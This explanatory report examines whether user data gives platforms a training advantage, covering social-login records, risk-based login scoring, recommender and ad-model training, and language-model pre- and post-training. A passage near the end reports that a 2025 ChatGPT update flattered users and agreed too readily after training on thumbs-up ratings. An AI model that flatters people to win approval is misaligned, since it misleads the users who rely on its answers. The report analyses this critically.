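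The site never sees the password. It can store the details in the token, plus everything the commuter then does on its pages.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began offering its own sign-in on 29 July 2026 with six partners, including the note-taking service Notion and the coding platform GitLab, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Sign in with ChatGPT* (2026). Partners receive only the user's name, email address and profile picture, according to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*. But OpenAI may record the account, the outside service, the permissions that service requested and received, and whether the sign-in succeeded. It may also record the internet (IP) address, a rough location, the browser and device identifiers.

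The cookie in step 5 leaves a large gap in the provider's record. If the commuter reads recipes every day for a month without signing out, the site logs 30 visits and the provider may log only one sign-in. The provider sees more if the site also loads the provider's code, which can report each page view. This makes login data and tracking data easy to confuse.

Google and Microsoft, which also build language models, have offered social login for years. OpenAI's version is new in letting people use their ChatGPT plan's allowance inside some partners' tools, if they approve this separately. The tool's requests then presumably run on OpenAI's models. Those requests would reveal far more about how people work than the sign-ins do, though OpenAI could train on them only if its terms allowed it. The sign-in itself doesn't give the partner any ChatGPT conversations.

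### Catching a stolen password

Risk-based authentication is a check that runs after someone has entered the right password. The service scores how unusual the login looks and asks for more proof, such as a code sent by email, if the score is high. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published a method for this that they tested on logins to LinkedIn, the professional network. In its simplest form, the score is

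score = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | user)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | user)] × …

where each x is a feature of the login, p(x) is its share of everyone's logins and p(x | user) is its share of this user's. The top of each fraction stands in for an attacker, who knows the password but otherwise resembles a random member of the public. The invented figures below are for the commuter.

| Feature | Share of everyone's logins | Share of the commuter's logins | Ratio |
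|---|---|---|---|
| Usual phone | 4% | 80% | 0.05 |
| Usual internet provider | 2% | 80% | 0.025 |
| 8 a.m. | 6% | 30% | 0.2 |
| New laptop | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Foreign internet provider | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 3 a.m. | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |

The usual login scores 0.05 × 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.00025. A new laptop at home at 8 a.m. scores 0.01, and a new laptop abroad at 3 a.m. scores 40. With a threshold of 1, only the last login triggers a request for proof.

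The commuter has never logged in from abroad, so that share would be zero and the score infinite. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for values that haven't appeared yet, and they reserve more when a new address belongs to an internet provider or country the user has logged in from before. Their tests used only the IP address and the browser's description of itself. They didn't test the hour of login, but a rough analysis suggested that the time between logins barely distinguishes attackers from account owners.

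They took login histories from the second half of 2014 and tested the score on about 300,000 legitimate logins from the following six months, together with real attacks. With the threshold set so that 10 percent of legitimate users would face a challenge, the score caught 89 percent of takeover attempts. A simpler rule, which flags any login from a new country, stopped 99 percent of attempts by a network of hijacked computers but only about 7 percent of the accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. The full model caught 95 percent of the network's attempts and 77 percent of the compromised accounts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple rule, because the compromised accounts had by definition slipped past LinkedIn's existing defences, which already checked the country.

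The method uses several kinds of data, and the experiments show how much some of them matter:

- **Confirmed takeovers.** Freeman and colleagues used these to learn how much weight each feature deserves. Weighting raised detection from 75 to 89 percent.
- **Reputation scores**, which rate how likely an address or browser is to belong to an attacker. Without them, detection of compromised accounts fell from 77 to 60 percent. For a simulated attacker who copied the victim's browser and country, it fell from 74 to 19 percent.
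- **The user's own history.** Members with at least eight past logins were hardly better protected than those with fewer, at 77 against 75 percent of compromised accounts.

The valuable records are those about attackers, and a large service collects more of them because more attackers try it. A startup can get some of the benefit without such records. According to Freeman's *Server-side Second Factors*, a new service with no confirmed takeovers can still use the method. Other companies sell reputation scores, but Freeman and colleagues tested only LinkedIn's own, so it is unclear how much bought scores would help a startup.

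The best evidence on scale comes from *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), in which Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues applied the same basic score to 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, over about a year. They simulated attackers who knew the password and the victim's location, device and browser. The service needed about eight stored logins per user to block 99.5 percent of these attackers while challenging the typical user at fewer than half of logins. The median user had logged in only twice, so even a service with millions of users can lack enough login history for most of them.

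An earlier study ran the same analysis on a service with 780 users. Telenor had more than 4,000 times as many, but the results were much the same, and its challenges mostly declined a little more slowly as users' login histories grew. The comparison may hide some benefit of scale, because most of the small service's users lived in one city, where an unusual location is easier to spot. Even so, it gives little sign of a large training advantage.

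Wiefling and colleagues also tried adding data about attackers, but got worse results than LinkedIn. They counted how often each browser and address appeared in failed logins. Because attackers tend to choose popular browsers, ordinary users of those browsers began to look suspicious, and the system had to challenge legitimate users more often to block the same share of attacks. LinkedIn had a dedicated reputation system, which probably explains most of the difference. Failed logins aren't much use until someone works out which of them were attacks, and Telenor's security team had confirmed only 87 successful takeovers.

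Very little of this data is public. The researchers had to delete Telenor's records for privacy reasons, but they released a synthetic dataset with similar statistics. A startup can use it to test its software, but not to learn which addresses attackers are currently using. The large services also keep their methods mostly secret, so Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth had to probe eight of them from outside for *Is This Really You?* (2020).

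A startup can also avoid the problem by accepting social logins. If the recipe site takes only Google accounts, Google does the checking. But a break-in at the login provider can spread to the sites that rely on it. A 2018 attack on Facebook's login affected at least 50 million users and thousands of sites, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Trapped in the Data-Sharing Dilemma*.

### Why sites adopt a rival's login

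Sign-in records are useful for advertising mainly because they link other records. Suppose the commuter sees an ad for a frying pan on Facebook on a phone, then buys the pan two days later on a laptop, from a shop where the commuter signs in with Facebook. Facebook's training data will count the ad as a failure unless the company can connect the two devices. If the shop reports the purchase and the login identifies the account, the ad counts as a success. Quartz's *How Facebook and Google are taking over your online identity* describes this kind of matching, which Facebook said it did on anonymised data that it analysed only in aggregate.

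A shop or news site that adopts a platform's social login may be helping a company that competes with it for advertising money. *Winners, Losers, and Facebook* (Kraemer, Schnurr and Wohlfarth, 2019) models this choice using game theory. In the model, two specialist sites, such as sports news sites, compete with each other for readers and with the platform for advertisers. The login makes a site more convenient and passes data in both directions between the site and the platform.

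The platform gains more from social login than the site does. A sports site can already guess that its readers might want running shoes, but a social network's audience is so mixed that learning which users read sports news helps it a lot.

A site may still adopt the login, as these invented profits show:

| | Site B keeps its own login | Site B adopts the social login |
|---|---|---|
| **Site A keeps its own login** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 12 |
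| **Site A adopts the social login** | A 12, B 7 | A 9, B 9 |

Sites A and B each earn more by adopting social login, whatever the other does. So both adopt, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each earns 9 instead of 10 because the platform now targets ads better. According to the University of Passau's *Data Sharing*, this prisoner's dilemma becomes more likely the harder the sites compete with each other. Users benefit if they care more about convenience than privacy.

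Kraemer and colleagues show that this can happen, but under other conditions the login benefits the sites. Wohlfarth (2018), in *Data as a Competitive Resource*, points out that the model leaves out users' decisions about how much data to give. For a startup, the most important condition is probably how it makes money. A site that earns its money from subscriptions doesn't compete with Facebook for advertisers, so it can offer the convenience of social login and lose little.

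In MIT Sloan Management Review, the three researchers suggest that sites that depend on advertising stay ready to drop social login, disguise their page addresses so that the provider learns less, or build a shared login with competitors. Shared logins have existed for years without catching on. The researchers also think a site can keep benefiting from social login if it uses the data in a way its rivals can't, as a music service might by making better recommendations.

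### What Facebook and Apple stopped sharing

Until 2014, an app that used Facebook login could, with a user's permission, read details about the user's friends, such as their likes, even if those friends had never heard of the app. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this access, and existing apps lost it a year later. After that, an app could see only the friends who had also signed in to it. If the commuter has 200 friends and two of them use a new music app, the app now learns of only those two connections.

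The old access helped startups get around the cold-start problem. A music app, for example, could guess a new user's taste from their friends' likes. The access also allowed serious abuse. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and Facebook later estimated that the quiz's developer may have obtained data on as many as 87 million people. The data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

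Some larger companies fared better than startups. The internal Facebook papers that the UK Parliament published in 2018 discussed continued access for selected firms, including Netflix and Airbnb. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, concluded that these firms had kept full access to friends' data. Facebook said it had let some developers see only lists of friends, with names and profile pictures.

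Facebook also announced an anonymous login in 2014, which would let people try an app without identifying themselves to it. AdExchanger's *Facebook's Anonymous Login Won't Destroy Third-Party Apps* noted that Facebook would still know which apps each person had tried, kept and ignored. Apple's sign-in, introduced in 2019, similarly limits what apps learn about users without reducing what the provider can see. Users can hide their email address from an app, and Apple, which knows the real address, gives the app a made-up one that forwards messages. The app can still write to the user, but can't use the address to match them with a customer list from elsewhere.

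### How much do sign-ins add to richer records?

For most products, Google gains little from training on its login records, because a phone's usage log also includes visits that need no new sign-in. Coverage is also limited. *Navigating the password jungle*, a study by the German research institute WIK, found that 13 percent of internet users rely on social logins. In another WIK study, *The competitive impact of single sign on and login services*, almost 60 percent of those who used social logins used Facebook's, or about 7 percent of everyone surveyed. Habits may have changed since, but records that cover a small minority of people, and each of them rarely, are a poor basis for a general model of what people like.

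Login data matter more to a company with no operating system. Facebook can see from its sign-ins which new apps people join, the kind of business intelligence it once got from Onavo. OpenAI is in a similar position and now sells advertising, so it has some of Facebook's reasons for linking people across services. However, it says it collects the sign-in data to authenticate users, apply organisations' settings and protect the login.

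Account-takeover detection is the product that depends most on login records, but a startup can collect them without a platform. It can run logins for many other companies, as Auth0 does, and learn about attackers from all of them. Measuring advertising across a person's devices also depends on sign-ins, but mostly on those to the platform's own services. Facebook already knows who is using a phone when someone opens its app there, and a social login on a shop's site only lets it recognize the same person on another device.

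## What do feed, purchase and advertising records train?

Social logins help Facebook connect an ad to a later sale. Records of such sales, and of what people watch, skip, like and buy on a platform itself, train recommenders, which choose posts, songs or products for each person, and advertising models, which predict who will respond to an ad. Large platforms have published many results on both kinds of model since 2024, and economists have run experiments that withheld some of the data.

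### How a recommender learns from a skip

Suppose the commuter opens a short-video app on the bus. The app can't run a large model on every video it holds, so a light model retrieves some candidates and a heavier one ranks them. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues, 2025) describes this common two-stage design. At LinkedIn, the ranking model scores roughly 500 to 1,200 candidates per request, according to *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

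The commuter watches a video about bread to the end, skips a football clip and likes a video about night trains. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, turn such a history into one sequence for Meta's ranking model:

bread, finished, football, skipped, night trains, liked

The model learns to predict each of a person's actions from everything before it, including the video they are reacting to. This resembles pre-training a language model, and every video the person sees supplies a label.

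The model estimates the probability of each possible response to a new video, and the platform combines these probabilities into a score. Suppose a finished video counts for 1 point and a like for 5. A video with a 60 percent chance of being finished and a 4 percent chance of a like scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Another with chances of 50 and 10 percent scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and is shown first. An online shop does the same with other actions. *SORT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, that predicts clicks, additions to the cart and purchases. LinkedIn's feed model also predicts long dwell, which is when someone lingers on a post.

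A platform gets labels only for the items it shows. If an app never shows a user a video about canals, it can't learn whether the user would have liked it. *UniScale* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the search engine of Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping app. Models that treat products the engine didn't show as unwanted score them lower each day, which makes them even less likely to appear. When people later clicked on or bought such a product through another part of the app, the team labelled it as wanted. Together with similar corrections for products that had appeared, this doubled the number of positive labels. A startup whose app has only one feed can't collect labels this way.

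### How an advertising model learns from a sale

Most sales that follow a Facebook ad happen on other companies' sites, where Facebook can't see them unless the seller reports them. Sellers mostly do this by adding a pixel, a piece of code from the advertising platform, to their pages. Meta's pixel can report about 20 standard events, including page views, additions to the cart and purchases, according to *PixelConfig* (2026).

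*Cookie Monster* (2024), a proposal for measuring ads more privately, gives the example of Ann, a runner who sees a Nike ad on Facebook and may later buy the shoes on nike.com. If Nike reports the sale and Meta can match it to Ann, it becomes a training example labelled "bought". Such a purchase is called a conversion, and records that a platform receives from other companies' sites and apps are called off-site tracking data.

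The model's predictions affect how much each chance to show an ad is worth. If a shoe shop will pay $40 for a new customer and the model gives Ann a 0.5 percent chance of buying, showing her the ad is worth 20 cents to the shop. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 4 cents. A platform that can't tell these cases apart will show the ad to many people who don't want shoes.

Purchases are strong evidence of what a person wants, but they are rare. In *LLaTTE*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of past events that Meta's advertising model uses for each person, keeping the total at 1,000. An equal mix of ads viewed and conversions worked best. Compared with that mix, the model's error was 0.105 percent higher with conversions alone and 0.15 percent higher with views alone. Both increases exceed the 0.02 percent change that the team regards as enough to affect revenue. A list of 1,000 conversions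 goes so far back that many no longer reflect what the person wants, whereas ad views are recent but weak evidence.

### Why a rival's records transfer poorly

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and word pieces. Zhai and colleagues put the vocabulary of a large platform's recommendation model in the billions, because every video, post and product is an entry and people add more every minute. The model learns a list of numbers for each item from how people react to it. A rival's log records reactions to the rival's items, most of which a startup doesn't have.

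In Meta's tests, a retrieval model that used only the content of items included the right one in its first 100 candidates 11.6 percent of the time. The full model, which learned from user behaviour, did so 36.9 percent of the time.

Logs also reflect the choices of the recommender that produced them. In music-listening records that the Russian technology company Yandex published in 2025, 49 percent of plays followed a recommendation. Khrylchenko and colleagues, who built a model for the same music service, say that learning from such logs partly means imitating earlier recommenders. A startup that trained on a competitor's logs would partly learn how the competitor's system picks from the competitor's catalogue.

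Even a company's own records can be hard to combine. When the Taobao team added shopping activity from the rest of the app to the training data for search, a standard model got worse, with its AUC falling by 0.43 percent. A model redesigned to handle the mixture gained 0.32 percent from the same data. Those records all came from one company's shoppers and products, so a competitor's logs would probably be even harder to use.

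*RecGPT* (2025), however, reports that a recommender improved in areas it had never seen as its training data grew, so some patterns of taste or habit must carry over. Khrylchenko and colleagues found that their models worked consistently when they described items by content and other details, without an identifier for each one. Wang and colleagues give their model no user identifiers and describe a person only by a profile and recent history. So a startup might get a useful starting model from someone else's logs, but it would still need its own users' reactions to its own items. Startups also can't expect to get Google's advertising records through the US search case, because the court declined to order Google to share them.

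### Do recommenders keep improving with more data?

Platforms usually test a new recommender by giving it to a random group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Several recent tests show large gains.

| Service | Data in the training experiments | Gain over the previous system in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, an unnamed service (Zhai and colleagues) | 100 billion examples | Main engagement measure +12.4% |
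| Ads on Facebook (Xiong and colleagues) | 30 billion examples | Conversions +4.3% |
| Yandex Music (Khrylchenko and colleagues) | Over 300 billion interactions in one year | Listening time +2.26%, chance of a like +6.37% |
| AliExpress (Wang and colleagues) | 9 billion product displays to 50 million users | Orders +7.47%, value of goods sold +8.65% |
| Taobao search (Yu and colleagues) | Billions of examples | Purchases +1.70%, value of goods sold +2.04% |

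These gains don't measure the value of data, because the companies also changed the model, and in most cases the old system had learned from similar logs. At AliExpress, the old system had trained on over a year of records, but the new model beat it using only the latest three months. A better design can therefore matter more than having four times as many logs, at least when the extra logs are old.

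Other experiments varied only the amount of data. Khrylchenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained recommender, a step equivalent to post-training, on either a week or a year of people's reactions to recommended tracks. They then measured how often it correctly picked which of two tracks a person had preferred. Adding the model's output to Yandex's existing system raised accuracy by 0.63 percent with a week's data and 2.32 percent with a year's.

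Longer histories also helped. The gain was 1.01 percent with each person's last 512 events, 2.32 percent with 2,048, and 2.77 percent with 8,192. Xiong and colleagues at Meta found that longer histories improved ad predictions more per unit of computing power than anything else they tried. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports a similar result, explaining that a longer history adds new information, while a bigger model only adds capacity.

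More data and larger models seem to work best together. Taobao's extra records raised AUC by 0.12 percent in a model with 40 million parameters and by 0.32 percent in one with 300 million. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested various changes to a recommender while increasing data and model size together, and the error always followed a power law. At LinkedIn, Xu and colleagues found that enlarging only one part of the model eventually stopped helping.

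The gains from computing power appear to be logarithmic. In Zhai and colleagues' results, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the ranking model's error by about 0.012. By their rule of thumb, a drop of 0.001 improves the service's main measures by about 0.5 percent, so ten times the computing power would improve them by about 6 percent, though the rule may not hold for such a large change. A startup with the same records but a tenth of the computing power would still be behind, and this difference in computing power probably accounts for much of the platforms' lead.

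### What public datasets can show

Startups can't get logs this large, but they can download some records of people's choices. In *Yambda-5B*, Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) compare the main collections with the music data they released for Yandex.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-32M, film ratings | 201,000 | 88,000 | 32 million |
| Netflix, film ratings | 480,000 | 18,000 | 100 million |
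| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 55 million | 48 million | 572 million |
| Criteo, ad clicks | Not identified | Not identified | 4 billion |
| Yambda-5B, music | 1 million | 9.4 million | 4.8 billion |

The comparison also includes a collection of 27 billion music plays, but in 2025 researchers could no longer get it. Yambda covers 11 months of plays, likes and dislikes, and marks whether a recommendation led to each event, so researchers can separate people's own choices from Yandex's recommendations. Khrylchenko and colleagues used more than 60 times as much data as Yambda contains. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users that logs more than 50 billion interactions a day. At that rate, it would match Yambda's total in about two and a half hours.

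A music startup couldn't use Yambda to recommend songs directly, because the release replaces the names of users, tracks and artists with numbers. A model could learn that people who play track 512 often play track 9,040, but the startup wouldn't know what either song was. The startup could still use the data to choose a model design before it had many users.

Yandex's own tests also give a rough idea of how much more users help. Ploshkin and colleagues made smaller versions of the data by picking users at random and keeping their full histories. They trained standard recommenders on each version and scored the top ten suggestions with NDCG, a measure that rises when the tracks a person plays next appear near the top.

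| Method | 10,000 users | 100,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks that are popular now | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Tracks similar to those the person played | 0.078 | 0.071 | No result |
| BPR, which learns from pairs of tracks | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| SASRec, which reads the history in order | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.065 |

Having 100 times as many users hardly improved any of these methods, and the best score came from the smallest version of the dataset. The comparison slightly disadvantages the larger versions, because they contain up to ten times as many tracks, which makes the right one harder to find. The models tested are also much smaller than the ones platforms use. Still, the results suggest that a music startup with 10,000 active listeners could build a decent basic recommender.

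*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (Abdou, 2026) seems to point the other way. In tests on 11 public datasets, with between 100,000 and 100 million interactions, accuracy usually kept rising as data was added, with no clear limit. The largest sample gave the best result in about three-quarters of the test series. But Abdou made the smaller samples by removing the same proportion of each person's history, so the larger samples had more records per person. Yandex's smaller versions instead kept complete histories for fewer people. Both results make sense if a recommender gains more from having more records per person than from having more people, as Hagiu and Wright's within-user learning would suggest.

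### What happens without the data?

Two large field experiments measured what platforms lose when they can't use some of these records, and both found that small or niche sellers were hurt most.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, studied more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They first estimated how many extra customers (people who would not have bought without the ad) each campaign brought in when Meta used off-site data to decide who should see the ads. Then they estimated how the same campaigns would do if Meta could no longer use off-site data for this and had to aim for something it could see itself, such as a click.

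An extra customer cost the median advertiser $38.16 with the off-site data. Without it, the median loss in effectiveness would raise that cost to $49.93, or 31 percent more. A budget of $1,000 would bring in 20 customers instead of 26. Wernerfelt and colleagues also found that ads using off-site data brought in more long-term customers per dollar, and that small advertisers lost disproportionately without it. An earlier version of the study put the increase in cost at 37 percent.

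The Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the value of offsite data to advertisers on Meta* gives a likely reason why niche sellers need offsite data. Many people might want ordinary trainers, so even a badly targeted ad reaches some buyers. A shop selling orthopaedic hiking boots has few possible customers, and what similar people bought elsewhere may be the best clue to who they are.

At least two of the researchers worked at Meta during the study, and Meta has an interest in showing that tracking helps small firms. But the random design makes it harder to get a favourable answer by accident. The experiment can't show what would happen if every advertiser lost the data at once, since ad prices would probably change.

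In the other experiment, which covered 555,800 people, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, worked with Alibaba to turn off personal data in recommendations for a random group of its customers. Without personal data, the system recommended a narrower range of products, and clicks, browsing and sales all fell sharply. Sun and colleagues found the worst effects for niche merchants and for the customers who had the most to gain from online shopping. Some of the team worked for Alibaba, which would have to follow any new rules on personal data.

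Alibaba's result is mostly about personalisation. It shows how much a recommender depends on data about the individual user, which a startup can collect from its own customers over time. The Meta experiment is closer to showing a training advantage, because Meta uses purchases on other sites as training labels for its advertising model.

Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2018), in *Targeting and Privacy in Mobile Advertising*, compared types of information using a month of records from the largest in-app advertising network in an Asian country. They trained a model on 161 features to predict clicks and measured its accuracy against predictions made with no targeting. Information about the person's past behaviour improved the accuracy measure by 12.14 percent, context (when and where the ad appeared) by 5.25 percent, and both together by 17.95 percent. A startup can get contextual information from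 its first day because it requires no tracking.

They then simulated a ban on device identifiers, which let a network recognise the same phone across apps. When the model had to use internet addresses instead, the total gain fell to 13.38 percent. Longer histories made the behavioural part worse because the model mixed up people who shared an address. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) reports a similar result for websites that sell ad space, where a user identifier was worth far more than the user's browsing history.

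### Apple's tracking prompt

Since iOS 14.5, released in April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier. After the change, advertisers could still learn how many sales a campaign produced, but often late and only as totals, which are of little use for training a model on individual people.

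In Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan's simulation, losing device identifiers removed about a quarter of the gain from targeting. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's iOS privacy changes would cost the company about $10 billion in sales that year, or some 8 percent of its 2021 revenue. Meta's revenue fell by about 1 percent in 2022 and then grew by about 16 percent in 2023.

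This apparently strong recovery in revenue is a poor measure of how well the models recovered, because growth in online advertising slowed across the industry in 2022 after a boom the year before, and Meta was also competing with TikTok. Meta rebuilt part of what it had lost by encouraging sellers to report purchases directly from their own servers and by using models to estimate the conversions it could no longer see. It also kept its records of what people do inside Facebook and Instagram, which the prompt doesn't cover. By 2026, Xiong and colleagues' model was again learning from histories that mixed ad views with conversions. Smaller advertising networks had fewer records of their own, so the prompt may have increased Meta's lead over them while reducing its sales.

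Apple probably gained from its tracking prompt, because it sells ads in its App Store's search results and sees the search, the ad and the installation without needing another company's records. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported estimates by Branch, a company that measures app marketing, that Apple's share of iPhone app installations from ads had risen from 17 to 58 percent in a year. Some of that rise is probably not real, because the prompt made it harder to credit installations to other networks' ads. But the prompt shows how an operating system's owner can lower the quality of its competitors' training data without improving its own.

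### How TikTok built a strong feed

TikTok's ability to compete with Facebook, Instagram and YouTube is surprising if recommenders improve with more data. The Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok outside China in 2017, and by September 2021 it had a billion monthly users. When TikTok started, the incumbents had many times more records of people's behaviour, and they owned the social networks where people already had friends.

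Most of those records were the wrong kind for training a feed like TikTok's. Facebook had data on whose posts people liked, but the judge in the US government's case against Meta found that TikTok's main feed depends on what each user does with the videos. A list of someone's friends does little to predict whether they will finish a 20-second video by a stranger. Similarly, the founder of the startup x.ai said that Google's mail archive contained no examples of the task he was working on.

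Short videos also produce records unusually quickly. The platform in *UniFormer* logs about 125 interactions per user per day. At that rate, a new user would take just over two weeks to produce 2,048 interactions, the history length that brought Yandex most of its gain. Users in Yandex's music data averaged about 14 events a day and would need nearly five months. These numbers come from different services, and some of the 125 interactions may describe the same video, but the difference is large. An app that shows one video at a time also records a clear response to each one, while someone scrolling through a page of posts may not have noticed many of them.

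TikTok wasn't a typical startup. ByteDance had run a personalised news app, Toutiao, since 2012 and a Chinese short-video app, Douyin, since 2016, so its engineers had already built recommendation systems. In 2017 it bought Musical.ly, a lip-synching app popular with American teenagers, and in 2018 it moved those users to TikTok. It also spent heavily on advertising. In Aridor and colleagues' simulations, a company with a better learning method still needed some early users who would put up with its experiments, and ByteDance could pay to attract them. A small company with the same idea would have to find a community that wanted its videos even before the recommendations were good.

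Advertising was the harder part to build, since a new platform has no record of who buys what. But sellers own their sales records and can share them with several platforms. TikTok offers its own tracking pixel, which a shop can install on the same page as Meta's. Each platform can then learn from the same purchase if it can match the buyer to one of its users. This is much easier for a platform with a billion users than for one with 10,000.

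## Does private user data make better language models and agents?

A feed such as TikTok's has to learn from its own viewers, but a language model can learn mostly from public web pages, which a startup can crawl too. Platforms hold text that outsiders can't read, such as emails and private documents, and AI companies of every size collect conversations with their chatbots. How much these records help seems to depend on the stage of training and on whether they show a person reacting to the model's own work.

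### Gemini and Google's search records

Google has the largest search log, but it judged that pre-training its Gemini models on the log wasn't worthwhile. The reason can't have been a lack of text, because if the average search has four words, the 140 billion or more searches that Google handles in 70 days contain at least 560 billion words, as much as a large collection of web text. But a search such as "night bus 14" is a fragment that thousands of people type, and the log records which page they clicked but no written answer. A model that learns to complete such fragments learns what people ask, which probably helps a search box more than a chatbot.

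The evidence on post-training is less clear. Google's Search team adjusts Gemini's base models for search. Mehta said the team might use some search data to do so, but he called the evidence of training on user interactions "sparse". He refused to make Google share the data because Gemini had no distinct advantage over other chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, Google's apparent inability to turn its dominance in search into a quick lead in AI was a major factor when he considered tougher sanctions.

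Another article from the same outlet, *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, objected that the ruling dismissed Google's advantages in training data, and said that no AI rival has a customer base close to Google's. That customer base mostly helps Google put Gemini in front of people. The judge's reasoning does have a gap, though, because Gemini could have gained from search data and still only matched its rivals if Google was behind in something else. Training the same model with and without the search data would settle the question, but Google hasn't published such a test.

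OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without owning a phone operating system, a dominant search engine or a large feed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two companies' newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and describes Google's Gemini 4 Neon as an impressive improvement but still overrated.

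OpenAI has plenty of user data. Google estimated that ChatGPT received about 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, against 140 million for the Gemini app. Anthropic is a better test of whether the number of chats decides a model's quality. OpenAI calculated that Claude had 3 percent of the US chatbot market in December 2024 and ChatGPT about 85 percent. Yet Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's best model at the time scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's scored 164, with Anthropic ahead on software engineering. This suggests that the number of chats does not decide quality. However, the market shares may leave out much of Claude's use by programmers, so the gap in useful data was probably smaller than 85 to 3.

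### Pre-training on posts, videos and email

Emails can be used for pre-training without labels, because the model only has to predict each next word. But private text carries a risk that public text mostly doesn't, because a model can memorise and repeat rare strings, such as a phone number in someone's inbox.

The large platforms have mostly drawn their line between public and private content:

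- **Google** confirmed in 2025 that it uses part of YouTube's library to train its models. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which describes a feature that lets Gemini look things up in a user's other Google services, the company says it doesn't train directly on Gmail inboxes or Google Photos libraries.
- **Meta** said in April 2025 that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, as it already did elsewhere, and on questions people ask its assistant. It excludes private messages between friends and family.
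- **Microsoft** said in 2024 that it doesn't train its foundation models on customers' data from Microsoft 365 apps such as Word and Excel. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, does use members' profiles and public posts to train models that write text.
- **X** trains Grok, the chatbot from its sister company xAI, on public posts unless users opt out. In June 2025 it also barred outside developers from using posts to train large models.

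None of these companies has published a measurement of how much its users' posts improve a language model. Meta and xAI have huge feeds to draw on, yet neither tops Epoch's index, although their models might have done worse without the posts. Posts are short, and many repeat news that is also on the web. Fresh posts should help a chatbot answer questions about the last hour, but it can look up those posts when someone asks, without training on them.

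Video is more promising for the platforms. A model that generates film clips needs a lot of footage, and YouTube has more than anyone. But most of that footage is public, so Google's advantage over a startup depends on how well it can stop others from copying the videos. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Nobody else can copy YouTube's record of who watched what, which is used to train recommenders.

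### Post-training on chats and ratings

In post-training, a company can remove personal details from a good chat and use it as an example for the model to imitate. It can also keep only the user's question and pay an expert, or use a stronger model, to write a better answer.

Ratings go through a further step. Suppose the chatbot gives two answers to the same question and the user prefers answer A. Developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r, and they typically use the formula

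probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

Training a model on human preferences doesn't necessarily require as many ratings as a large platform collects. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and evaluators preferred the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But most of the requests came from OpenAI's own customers. A startup could have paid for the rankings but might have struggled to invent realistic requests.

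User ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and later said this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up has much the same weakness as a click, because someone who asks about a rash can tell whether the answer was friendly but often not whether it was right.

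AI companies still want user data. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless users opt out. Anthropic, which had not done so by default, announced in August 2025 that it would start training on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. It evidently expects to benefit, but it was already building frontier models before the change.

Microsoft's GitHub announced a similar policy for its coding assistant, Copilot, in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). From 24 April 2026, the policy covers individual users who don't opt out. It exempts business customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic also leave their business customers' data out of training by default.

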